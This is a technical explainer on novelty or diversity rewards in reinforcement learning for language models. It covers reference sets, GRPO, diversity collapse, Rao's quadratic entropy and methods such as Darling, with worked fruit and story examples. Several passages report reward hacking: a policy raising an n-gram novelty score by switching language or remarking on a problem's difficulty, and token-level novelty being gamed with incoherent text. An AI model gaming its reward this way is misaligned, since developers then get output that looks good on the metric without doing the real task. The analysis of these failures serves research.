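# Choosing what novelty is measured against in language model training

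## How a novelty reward works and why it needs a reference set

A novelty reward is a training signal that gives a language model a higher score for text that differs from some other text. Developers use it because models that have gone through the usual training tend to give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question, and their answers to different questions can also resemble one another. The reward can't be calculated until the developer chooses the texts to compare against, which are called the reference set. These might be the model's other answers to the same question, a store of its older answers, a body of human writing, or another model's answers. Changing the reference set changes what the training rewards, even if nothing else changes.

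### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a given prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy.

In each step of reinforcement learning, the training program samples one or more responses to a prompt from the current policy, and a scorer gives each finished response a single number, the reward. The scorer may be a model trained on human preferences, a rule such as a check of the final answer, or a second language model acting as judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts reward sources this way. The program then compares the reward with a baseline to get the advantage,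 a signed number that determines how strongly the step raises or lowers the probability of that response. It updates the model's parameters to make this change, and the next step samples from the updated policy. Training does not directly raise or lower the probability of a response that the policy never samples.

Methods differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang and colleagues count among the two methods that dominate current practice, samples a group of K responses to one prompt and uses the group's mean reward:

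A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K) / K

Here r_i is the reward of response i and A_i is its advantage. If two of four responses are correct, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Many implementations also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A group whose responses all earn the same reward therefore has zero advantages and contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. *SCOPD* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports a GRPO run in which all four sampled responses from the starting model were already correct for over half of the prompts. Only about a third of the groups had mixed outcomes, and accuracy did not change over 2,500 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to keep only prompts that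 the current model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A novelty reward instead gives four correct responses unequal rewards when they differ from the reference set by different amounts.

### Why quality alone narrows the outputs

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers and one wrong one. The policy gives the common correct answer a probability of 0.6, the rare correct answer 0.1 and the wrong answer 0.3. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the expected reward is 0.7. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The expected update to an answer's score is then proportional to p(r − 0.7), where p is the answer's probability and r is its reward. This gives +0.18 for the common correct answer, +0.03 for the rare one and −0.21 for the wrong one. The two correct answers get the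 same reward, but the common one gains six times as much purely because it is sampled six times as often, so the gap between them widens.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied what happens after a model stops making errors. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes between points in a random network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on the training pairs reached 100 percent and stayed there, but the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples per pair of endpoints kept falling until the model produced only one route per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs also declined as the variety disappeared. They proved a matching theorem that when only valid next steps remain, the expected divergence between a uniform choice among those steps and the policy never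 decreases from one update to the next.

The setting is a toy, and the theorem covers plain policy gradient without a baseline. GRPO's group mean would stop this late drift, since an all-correct group has zero advantages. It does not stop the earlier widening, and it gives little protection when the scorer is a reward model, whose graded scores seldom tie. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, ran GRPO with a reward model on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. During training, responses to the same prompt became more similar on average in both meaning and style. The trained model's lead over its starting point also shrank when each was given more attempts and only the best one counted, which suggests that part of the gain came from raising the probability of good responses the starting model could already produce.

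It is less clear how much of the narrowing reinforcement learning causes in a full-scale pipeline. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from the open Olmo 3 models at each training stage and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct version removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity. Averaged over 15 tasks, the same stage removed only 5 percent, and in the Think version it restored 4 percent. The larger average losses came earlier, especially in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses. That stage removed 62 percent for Think and 38 percent for Instruct. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent. Some of the lost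 diversity consisted of wrong answers, so not all of it is worth restoring. A policy may therefore already be narrow when reinforcement learning begins, in which case a novelty reward has to widen it rather than just keep it from narrowing further.

The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started from. Wang and colleagues worked out where training comes to rest with such a penalty. Each option that survives has a probability proportional to

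(starting probability) × exp(s / λ)

where s is the chance that the option leads to a valid result and λ is the strength of the penalty. Equally good options share the same exponential factor, so they keep the proportions they had at the start. In the route-finding experiments a stronger penalty left more distinct routes and lower training accuracy. The penalty can preserve variety that the starting model had. It gives no reason to make a rare good answer more common than it was, and that is the job of a novelty reward.

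### The novelty score

A novelty score is a number for how far a response lies from its reference set. It needs a distance d(y, z) between two texts, and a rule for combining the distances from the response y to all the members z of the reference set R. Two rules are usual:

Mean form: N(y) = the average of d(y, z) over all z in R

Nearest form: N(y) = the smallest d(y, z) over all z in R

The two can give very different results. Suppose the reference set holds ten fruit names, six apple, three banana and one mango, and the distance between two names is 0 if they are the same fruit and 1 if they are different.

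| Response | Mean form | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.4 | 0 |
| banana | 0.7 | 0 |
| mango | 0.9 | 0 |
| quince | 1 | 1 |

The mean form measures how rare an answer is in the reference set, while the nearest form measures whether the answer is there at all, so the size of the set matters more for the nearest form. If a source gives mango one time in ten, a sample of ten answers will lack mango about 35 percent of the time, while a sample of a hundred will almost always include it. The mean score for mango stays close to 0.9 at either size. The mean form has a different weakness when distances are graded. If the reference texts fall into two tight, equally large clusters, an exact copy of a text in one cluster still scores about half the distance between the clusters, whereas the nearest form gives it zero.

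Some novelty scores compromise between averaging over the whole reference set and using only the closest match. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) averages embedding distance over the k nearest members of a corpus. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) combines a response's mean similarity to its group with its similarity to the closest match.

The distance can come from exact match, embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other) or a judge model. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) found that judges told what counts as a difference for the task correlated best with human same-or-different labels. The correlations were about 0.9 for these judges, 0.8 for embeddings and 0.65 for word overlap. Any of these distances works with any reference set.

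Some novelty rewards have no explicit reference set but still compare a response with something. Yang and colleagues describe rewards that treat low-probability tokens as novel, which in effect compares a response with what the model was likely to write. They also describe a method that estimates how often a reasoning path has occurred before, which works as a compressed record of past outputs. They warn that a model can raise a token-level novelty score by writing incoherent text.

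That problem also affects novelty scores that don't work at the token level. "Carburettor" is at the maximum distance from every fruit in any reference set, so a novelty score needs a quality score beside it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* treats the majority answer in a group of responses as the correct one. The reward is 0.5 for a response that gives the majority answer and −1 for any other, plus β times the response's novelty. Novelty ranges from 0 to 1, so when β is above 1.5, a very novel minority answer can outscore a familiar majority answer. Results in the tests got worse when β was large.

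### The running example and three questions to ask of any reference

One small case is enough to compare the references. The prompt is "Name a fruit", and the policy gives four answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 |
| banana | 0.20 |
| mango | 0.08 |
| quince | 0.02 |

Two answers are either the same (distance 0) or different (distance 1). All four are correct, so a quality check gives each a reward of 1 and the policy doesn't change. Jain and colleagues have a category for prompts like this, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where the difference users notice is a different correct answer. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety is welcome depends on the task, and it clearly is welcome in this one.

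Two samples from this policy differ 46 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if all four answers were equally likely. A group of four samples is all apples in 24 percent of steps and contains a quince in about 8 percent, so any reward for quince will seldom apply.

A novelty reward can compare a response with four kinds of reference. The first is the other K − 1 responses in the same group, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). The second is an archive of outputs from earlier training steps. The third is human writing, which comes from outside the model. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) uses a text corpus this way, though to evaluate models rather than to reward them. The fourth is the output of other models, including a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

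Whether a response's novelty score changes during training depends on the reference set. Suppose the answer "quince" scores 1 early in a run. Against a fixed reference, such as a text corpus or a frozen model, it still scores 1 thousands of steps later, even if the policy by then answers "quince" every time. If the reference set is updated with the policy's outputs, the score falls as "quince" becomes common. The reward is then nonstationary, meaning the same response gets different scores at different times. The developer has to know which kind of reference is in use to interpret a falling reward curve.

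**Within-prompt and across-prompt variety.** A novelty reward can encourage variety within a prompt or across prompts. Within-prompt variety is the difference between repeated responses to one prompt, such as "apple" on one attempt and "mango" on the next. Across-prompt variety is the difference between responses to different prompts. A policy that always answers "quince" to "Name a fruit" and "porridge" to "Name a breakfast food" has across-prompt variety but no within-prompt variety.

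A novelty reward based on distance from a reference set favours outputs that the set lacks, even though the policy may already produce them often. Suppose a policy answers "apple" 70 percent of the time when asked to name a fruit. If quince were the most common fruit in the reference set and apple never appeared there, apple would earn the highest score and quince the lowest. Training would then push the policy further toward apple.

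## Deciding which kind of variety the training should produce

Before choosing a reference set, the developer needs to know which outputs should differ from which. The developer may want responses to the same prompt to differ from each other, responses to different prompts to differ, the model to keep producing new things as training goes on, or its writing to differ from that of people or other models. A reward that increases one of these kinds of variety can fail to increase the others, and some prompts call for no variety.

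### Matching the variety to the task

Variety among repeated answers to one prompt matters when many people ask the same thing, or when one person asks again hoping for a different answer. Jain and colleagues give the example "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice". A model that always replies 4 gives an acceptable answer each time but fails to simulate a die. People who ask only once gain little from this variety, though they may want several options within the one answer. Dhingra distinguishes variety within an answer from variety between answers, and reports that current models tend to include several views in a single answer at the expense of differences between answers.

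Variety across prompts matters when one reader sees many outputs. Suppose an editor requests thirty stories for a book, each from a different premise, and the model picks every hero's name from the same four. Each name then appears in about seven or eight stories, even though repeated requests for any one story would produce all four names.

Red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, calls for variety over the course of training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacking model and describes a penalty on new attacks that resemble ones that have already succeeded. Without a comparison with past attacks, the attacker could write four different attacks at every step and still repeat the same few dozen for the whole run.

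The novelty of a research idea or an advertising slogan should be measured against what people have already produced. A proposed experiment that a hundred laboratories have already run is worth little, even if the model rarely suggests it. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever produced them and ideas that are new in the history of human thought. The paper studies only novelty to the model, because novelty to humanity is nearly impossible to check outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics.

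Difference from other models matters when people use several assistants for the same job. Ten start-ups that ask ten different models for a company name want ten different names. Each model could suggest varied names and still draw on the same list as the others, so similarity between models has to be measured separately.

"What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" needs no variety because it has one correct answer, and Dhingra points out that researchers call departures from it hallucination. A novelty reward on such a prompt can only encourage errors or pointless rewording. Many other prompts need variety in only part of the response. For "How many divisors does 196 have?", another of Jain and colleagues' examples, the method can vary but the answer should stay the same. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain, where the drug facts and safe doses should be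 the same each time but the range of treatments should be broad.

The variety that helps training can also differ from the variety users want. A hard mathematics problem has one answer, but varied attempts help a model that can't solve it yet. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model loses variety on questions it has solved, it also loses variety on those it hasn't.

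These examples suggest making the decision prompt by prompt. Jain and colleagues do this when generating answers. A model first sorts the prompt into one of eight task types, and the instructions then specify the kind of difference that suits that type. A training program could use the same sorting step to drop the novelty reward from factual prompts.

### Twelve stories compared by the hero's name

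The difference between within-prompt and across-prompt variety is easiest to see in a small batch. A policy writes 12 stories, four for each of three prompts. The distance between two stories is 1 if their heroes have different names and 0 if the names match. A story's novelty score is its mean distance from the stories it is compared with.

In case X, every prompt gets four stories with the same four names: Mara, Ivo, Tess and Ben. In case Y, all four stories for a prompt share one name, which differs between prompts: Mara for the first, Ivo for the second and Tess for the third.

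Every story in case X scores 1.0 against its three groupmates, since none of them shares its hero's name, and every story in case Y scores 0. When the comparison is with all 11 other stories, a story in case X scores 9/11, or 0.82, because it shares its hero's name with one story from each of the other two prompts. A story in case Y scores 8/11, or 0.73, because it shares its hero's name with its three groupmates.

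The groupmate score doesn't reflect the repetition in case X, since it would be 1.0 whether the model used only four names or thousands. The score against all 11 does reflect it, but that score differs little between X and Y, although the two policies have opposite faults. A developer who saw the average rise from 0.73 to 0.82 couldn't tell whether the model had learned to vary its answers to one prompt or had only become slightly better at avoiding names it used elsewhere.

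Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, train with a reward close to the groupmate score. It rewards each story for named entities that other stories for the same prompt lack. The score for a name is 1 − (g − 1)/(G − 1), where G is the size of the group and g is the number of stories in it that contain the name. The method averages this over the names in the story and raises the result to a tunable power. With one name per story, it gives 1 in case X and 0 in case Y. A story with no names receives the average score of the stories that have them, so the policy can't gain by leaving names out. The reward also includes similar scores for genre, style and tone, but all of them compare stories only within the group, so they wouldn't discourage the editor's four recurring heroes.

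### Splitting total variety into two parts

A single pooled number can't separate the two faults, but there is a measure that splits exactly into a within-prompt and an across-prompt part. Rao's quadratic entropy, written Q, is the average distance between all pairs in a set of K outputs, including each output paired with itself:

Q = (1 / K²) × the sum of d(y_i, y_j) over all i and j

For names, Q is the chance that two stories drawn at random with replacement have heroes with different names. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the names.

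Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, explain the split with two forests that hold the same 50 species in the same numbers. In one forest every plot contains all 50 species. In the other each plot contains a single species, and the species changes from plot to plot. The forests have the same total variety, but only the first has variety inside a plot. In a training batch, the prompts are the plots:

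total Q = within-prompt part + across-prompt part

The within-prompt part is the average of the prompts' Q values. The across-prompt part starts from the difference between each name's share of a prompt's stories and its share of the whole batch. These differences are squared and summed for each prompt, and the sums are averaged over the prompts. With embeddings, the prompt's average embedding and the batch's average embedding replace the shares. The split is exact when every prompt has the same number of responses and the distance is either 0-or-1 distance or cosine distance between unit-length embeddings.

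In case X, each name has a share of 1/4 within every prompt, so each prompt's Q is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. The shares in the whole batch are also 1/4 each, so the across-prompt part is 0 and the total is 0.75.

In case Y, each prompt has one name with a share of 1, so the within-prompt part is 0. In the whole batch, each of the three names has a share of 1/3. For any one prompt, the squared differences are (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, so the across-prompt part and the total are both 0.67. The totals are slightly lower than the scores against the 11 other stories because they also compare each story with itself. In case Y, that makes 8 differing stories out of 12 rather than 8 out of 11.

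It helps to add a case Z, in which all 12 heroes have different names.

| Case | Score against groupmates | Score against all 11 others | Within-prompt part | Across-prompt part | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: same four names for every prompt | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Y: one name per prompt | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Z: twelve different names | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

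Case Z has a smaller across-prompt part than case Y, even though no two prompts in Z share a name. The across-prompt part measures how much of the variety depends on the prompt, and the prompt accounts for less of the variety when answers to a single prompt already differ widely. A developer who rewarded only the across-prompt part would therefore train the model toward case Y. It is safer to use the split as a diagnostic and show both parts on the training dashboard.

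Schaeffer and colleagues use the split to compare models rather than prompts. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models and found a within-model Q of 0.144 and a total Q of 0.301. Differences between the models account for the remaining 0.157, about half of the total.

The two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions in real training. *ORPO* (2024) introduces a method of training on human preferences and compares it with DPO, a widely used alternative, on the small model Phi-2. The paper measures how similar eight answers to the same prompt are, and how similar single answers to different prompts are. Answers from the ORPO version varied less within a prompt and more across prompts than those from the DPO version, a shift toward case Y. *ORPO* interprets the greater variety across prompts as a sign that the answers were more specific to their instructions. That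 is plausible, and it points to a difficulty, since answers to different prompts should differ anyway.

### Comparing a response with answers to other prompts

The groupmate score misses repetition across prompts. For names, adding the stories for other prompts to the reference set fixes this. Suppose the first prompt yields one story with the name Mara and three with Ivo, while all eight stories for the other two prompts use Mara. Against groupmates, the first prompt's Mara story scores 1.0 and each Ivo story scores 1/3, so training makes Mara more likely. Against all 11 other stories, the Mara story scores 3/11 and each Ivo story scores 9/11, so training favors Ivo, the rarer name in the batch.

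Names are a favourable case because a premise seldom dictates them. Whole texts, however, differ mainly because their prompts differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 (a distance of 0.89) between answers to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 (a distance of about 0.29).

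Taking these as typical distances, suppose the policy writes one story per prompt and repeats it word for word four times. Each story then scores (3 × 0 + 8 × 0.89) / 11 = 0.65 against the other 11. If the policy instead writes four stories with different ideas for each prompt, each scores (3 × 0.29 + 8 × 0.89) / 11 = 0.73. Complete repetition lowers the score by only about a tenth, because most of the score comes from the distance to stories for unrelated prompts, which the policy gets without varying its stories for any one prompt. The reduction is even smaller in a larger batch, where stories for the same prompt make up a smaller share of the reference set.

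A story that ignored its prompt would score higher than either, at 0.89, because it would be about 0.89 away from everything, including its groupmates. Measuring novelty against groupmates alone creates the same incentive, since going off topic raises that score from 0.29 to 0.89.

Pooling creates a further problem when the prompts are similar. If three prompts ask for bedtime stories about a lost mitten, a lost dog and a lost key, the stories will be alike partly because the prompts require it. A story can then score higher by dropping the gentle tone or leaving out the loss. *RISE-RL* (2026) addresses the single-prompt version of this problem by instructing judges not to treat similarities imposed by the prompt as low diversity. A judge comparing answers to different prompts would have to work out what each prompt required before applying that rule.

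The usual protection is a quality gate, which withholds the novelty reward from responses below a quality threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets the threshold separately for each prompt and gives off-topic or malformed responses no credit for being different. Depending on what the gate checks, though, an off-topic response can still pass. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos average three yes-or-no checks, for following the prompt, for completeness and for the absence of remarks about the story itself, and tune the threshold on held-out data. If that threshold were 2/3, a story that didn't follow its prompt could still earn the novelty reward by passing the other two checks.

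Few training methods pool references across a batch of prompts. The clear example, from Albalak and colleagues, compares primers, which are short texts on how to approach a prompt, rather than answers. One model writes a primer, and a second, frozen model answers the prompt given that primer. Training changes only the first model. One factor in its reward is the average distance between a primer and all the primers written for other prompts in the batch. With 256 prompts and eight primers each, every primer is compared with 2,040 others.

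This factor is meant to stop the model from settling on one generic primer that works for any prompt. Averaging cosine distance over such a large pool is close to measuring distance from the pool's average embedding, so the factor mainly penalises what the primers have in common. The reward multiplies this factor by others that protect relevance. A judge model scores each primer on five criteria, including specificity and faithfulness to the prompt, and a reward model scores the final answers against the original prompt without the primer. The judge's factor is the average of its five scores, so a primer that got zero for faithfulness and full marks on the rest would still receive 80 percent of the maximum. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the reward model.

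The complete system gave 22.8 out of 64 answers per prompt that were good, distinct from each other and unlike the untrained model's answers. The better of two methods that train the answering model directly gave 16.4. The main experiments compare whole training recipes, so they don't show how much of that gain came from comparing primers across prompts.

Other methods use the whole batch without comparing answers across prompts. *From the Inside Out* (2026) counts the distinct answers to each prompt and gives prompts with very few a lower training weight relative to the rest of the batch. It would treat case Y the same whether the three prompts produced three different heroes or all produced Mara.

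A developer who wants variety across prompts could avoid much of the topic problem by comparing only features that the prompts leave open, such as names, opening lines or endings, and exempting any that a prompt specifies. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's reward already extracts names, and counting them over the whole batch instead of one group would be a small change. No experiment has tested this suggestion yet.

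## Measuring novelty against other samples for the same prompt

GRPO already samples a group of responses to every prompt, so the easiest reference set for a response is the rest of its group, with no extra data to collect or store. Scoring novelty against the group rewards only variety among responses to the same prompt, and the score is nonstationary because the policy generates a new reference set at every step.

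### One training step with Darling

Darling, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies a quality score by a novelty score of this kind. For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. A classifier sorts them into classes with the same meaning. It learned to do this from pairs of responses that people had labelled as equivalent or different.
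3. Each response gets a novelty score equal to the share of its seven groupmates that belong to other classes.
4. The program multiplies the novelty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a quality score from a reward model.
5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each product to get the advantages.

The paper illustrates the third step with four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", so the classifier puts them in one class. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes in the group and scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all three others and score 3/3.

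Suppose the reward model gives the bug jokes 0.9 each and the other two 0.6 and 0.5. On quality alone the group's mean is 0.725, so training makes the bug jokes more likely and the others less likely. After the multiplication the four rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.575. The joke with a quality of 0.6 now has the same small positive advantage as the bug jokes.

Multiplying quality by novelty gives a worthless answer no reward for being unusual, since its quality score is 0. But many reward models also output negative scores, and among answers with negative scores the product favours duplicates. If two answers both have a quality score of −2, a unique one with novelty 1 gets −2, while a duplicate with novelty 2/3 gets about −1.33. Mapping the quality scores onto a positive range before multiplying avoids this.

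If all eight responses fall into one class, each has a novelty score of 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, recommended Amazon all four times it was asked for a shop that sells leather wallets. On a prompt like that, the model can learn variety only from the rare group in which one sample differs, or from other prompts. After Darling training, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy.

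### What the experiments found

The main experiments used two Llama models trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The comparison included ordinary GRPO, which rewards only quality, and GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives a higher reward to responses that the policy was unlikely to write. The table shows the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares the quality of answers.

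| Model | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

On the smaller model, Darling mostly prevented a loss of diversity. Its 5.49 distinct answers are close to the starting value, whereas GRPO alone removed about 60 percent of the distinct answers. On the larger model, which started out less diverse, Darling raised the number by 44 percent. More surprisingly, rewarding novelty as well as quality produced better answers than rewarding quality alone. The paper attributes this to wider exploration during training.

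Darling skips the common step of dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Restoring this step in the 8B experiment reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. The division gives every group the same spread of advantages, so when eight answers have nearly equal rewards, it magnifies small differences that may be noise in the reward model. Another test replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. Quality stayed about the same, but the number of distinct answers dropped to 3.59, because new wording is easier to produce than a new idea. On mathematics problems, this version scored below ordinary GRPO on the first attempt, and the policy raised its novelty score by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

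Darling, using a classifier trained for mathematics, did better than GRPO on four sets of competition problems. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, was 3.5 percentage points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@128 was 7.6 points higher for the smaller model and 10.2 points higher for the larger one.

Darling gave a weaker result in an independent run by Albalak and colleagues, who used it to train Qwen3-8B, again with eight responses per prompt, and sampled 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. The average number of distinct answers rose from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error, while judged quality rose from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100. A similar reward that used average embedding distance instead of the classifier raised the number of distinct answers to 37.1 but lowered quality to 87.5. The comparison included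 no run with quality as the only reward, so we can't tell how much variety Darling preserved.

The difference from the original result may come from details of the reward. Albalak and colleagues define GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, and if their Darling run kept it, the original tests would predict a loss of variety. They also multiplied Darling's novelty score by the raw output of the reward model. They set the quality threshold for the embedding version at −5, which suggests that negative outputs were common. If so, multiplying by novelty would have favoured duplicates in many groups.

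### What the reward pays for

The running example, with apple at 0.70, banana at 0.20, mango at 0.08 and quince at 0.02, shows where a reward of this kind leads. Each groupmate is an independent sample from the same policy, so it matches an answer y with probability π(y), the probability that the policy gives y. The expected share of groupmates that differ from y is therefore

expected score of y = 1 − π(y)

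This comes to 0.30 for apple, 0.80 for banana, 0.92 for mango and 0.98 for quince. In a small group the actual score varies around these values, and in a very large group it settles close to them. The other samples in the group are in effect an estimate of the policy, and the reward favors answers that the policy rarely gives.

Averaging over the answers, each weighted by its own probability, gives the average novelty score of the policy:

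average score = Σ π(y) × (1 − π(y)) = 1 − Σ π(y)²

This is the Q of the previous section, computed for the policy itself, and for the starting policy it is 0.46. To find the policy that makes it largest, write the sum for n possible answers as

Σ π(y)² = 1/n + Σ (π(y) − 1/n)²

The last term is zero when every answer has probability 1/n and positive otherwise, so the average score is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. With four fruits, the maximum is 0.75.

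The policy gets there because an answer's novelty score falls as the answer becomes more common. For the softmax policy from the first section, the expected update to each answer's softmax score is proportional to π(y) times the gap between its novelty score and the average. That gives −0.114 for apple, +0.067 for banana, +0.037 for mango and +0.010 for quince. Quince has the highest novelty score but the smallest increase, because the policy seldom samples it. Suppose training then overshoots and leaves quince at 0.40 and the other three at 0.20 each. Quince now has a novelty score of 0.60 and the others 0.80, so the next updates lower quince's probability. When all four reach 0.25, each has a novelty score of 0.75 and the expected updates are zero.

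The reward is therefore nonstationary, but it can still level off. A developer would see the average score climb from 0.46 to 0.75 and stop. A policy with n equally likely answers has an average score of 1 − 1/n, so this climb is equivalent to going from 1.9 equally likely answers to 4. The incentive fades as the policy becomes more varied. A policy with 20 equally likely answers averages 0.95 and one with 100 averages 0.99, so making the policy five times as varied adds only 0.04 to the reward.

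Quality changes the resting point. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse a reward that adds λ times the novelty score to a quality score f. The policy that maximises the total gives each answer the probability

π(y) = (f(y) − ν) / (2λ), or 0 if this is negative

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula expresses a balance: at the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing.

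Suppose four options have qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With any λ of 0.25 or less, the best policy always chooses the first option, so the bonus has no lasting effect. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the options probabilities of about 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04. With λ = 5, the probabilities are about 0.31, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21, so about a fifth of the answers have a quality of 0. A developer who adds the two scores has to find a λ between these extremes, and the right range depends on how far apart the qualities are.

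Gao and colleagues checked the theory by training a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts with four options of these qualities. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. In each of the twelve runs that had an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018 in total across the four options. The prediction depends on the training method as well as on λ, because subtracting the group mean weakens the novelty bonus.

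### Repeating the same answers at every step

This reward compares each answer only with the others in its group, so it ignores answers from earlier training steps. Suppose each group has four answers and the policy always gives "apple", "banana", "mango" and "quince" once each. Each answer scores 1.0, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the policy. After 1,000 steps, the policy has given 4,000 answers to the prompt but named only four fruits. A policy that named four new fruits at every step would earn the same 1.0 per answer.

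The exact version of this failure needs some coordination between the samples. If a policy draws each answer independently from four equally likely fruits, only 9 percent of its groups of four contain all four fruits. Independent sampling still allows a looser version. With 20 equally likely fruits, 73 percent of groups of four contain no repeats, and the average score is 0.95. A twenty-first fruit would score 1.0, only 0.05 more. If the policy gives it a probability of one in a thousand, it appears in about one group in 250. The new fruit does earn a higher reward, but the advantage is so small that quality differences or a KL penalty could easily outweigh it.

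Some methods coordinate the samples. *Forty Shades of Blue* puts a line such as "You are role 3" in front of the prompt and takes one response from each of six roles, so the policy could earn a full novelty score by learning a different fixed answer for each role. The trained model was more varied than that, naming 40 different shades in 100 responses to "Name a shade of blue", 122 percent more than before training.

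The reward also misses repetition across prompts, as in the twelve stories from the previous section. Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. Four equally likely answers are enough for someone who occasionally asks for a fruit, but not for an attacker model that has to keep finding new weaknesses. Adding quality to the reward doesn't help the attacker model, because an attack that worked last week still works in training today.

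### Other ways to score a response against its group

Several methods keep the groupmates as the reference and change the formula. The four jokes make the differences easy to see.

*DRA-GRPO* (2025) divides a response's reward by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to its groupmates. If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, each bug joke gets half its reward and the other two jokes keep all of theirs. When an answer appears n times, each copy gets 1/n of its reward, so the copies together earn the same total however many there are. In a large group, training balances when each answer's probability is proportional to its quality, so better answers stay more common even when every answer is acceptable. The effect is milder when similarity is measured with embeddings, because responses to one prompt usually resemble each other anyway. In a group of six, a response with an average similarity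 of 0.8 to its groupmates has its reward divided by 5, and a response with an average of 0.7 has it divided by 4.5.

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses the nearest form, the distance to the closest groupmate. Both bug jokes then score 0 because each has an exact match, and the other two score the maximum. The paper uses this form so that one outlier can't raise the scores of several near-identical responses, as it does with an average.

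Leave-one-out credit measures how much the group's variety would fall without a given response. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each response, take m, its average similarity to its groupmates.
2. Take D, the average of −log(1 + m) over the group. D is 0 when all responses are unrelated and −0.69 when they are identical.
3. Remove one response, compute D again for the rest, and subtract this from the original D. The difference is the credit of the removed response.
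4. Add λ times the credit to the response's ordinary GRPO advantage.

For the four jokes, D is −0.14. Without one of the bug jokes, the remaining three are all different and D is 0, so each bug joke has a credit of −0.14. Without one of the distinct jokes, the bug jokes make up two thirds of the group and D is −0.27, so each distinct joke has a credit of +0.13. A duplicate therefore gets a negative credit, whereas Darling only gives it a smaller share of its reward. The credit includes how much a duplicate lowers the other copy's score, and Li and colleagues prove that a response's credit falls whenever it becomes more similar to any other response in the group.

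| Score | Each bug joke | Each distinct joke |
|---|---|---|
| Darling, share of groupmates that differ | 0.67 | 1 |
| *DRA-GRPO*, factor applied to the reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| *Forty Shades of Blue*, nearest groupmate | 0 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, leave-one-out credit | −0.14 | +0.13 |

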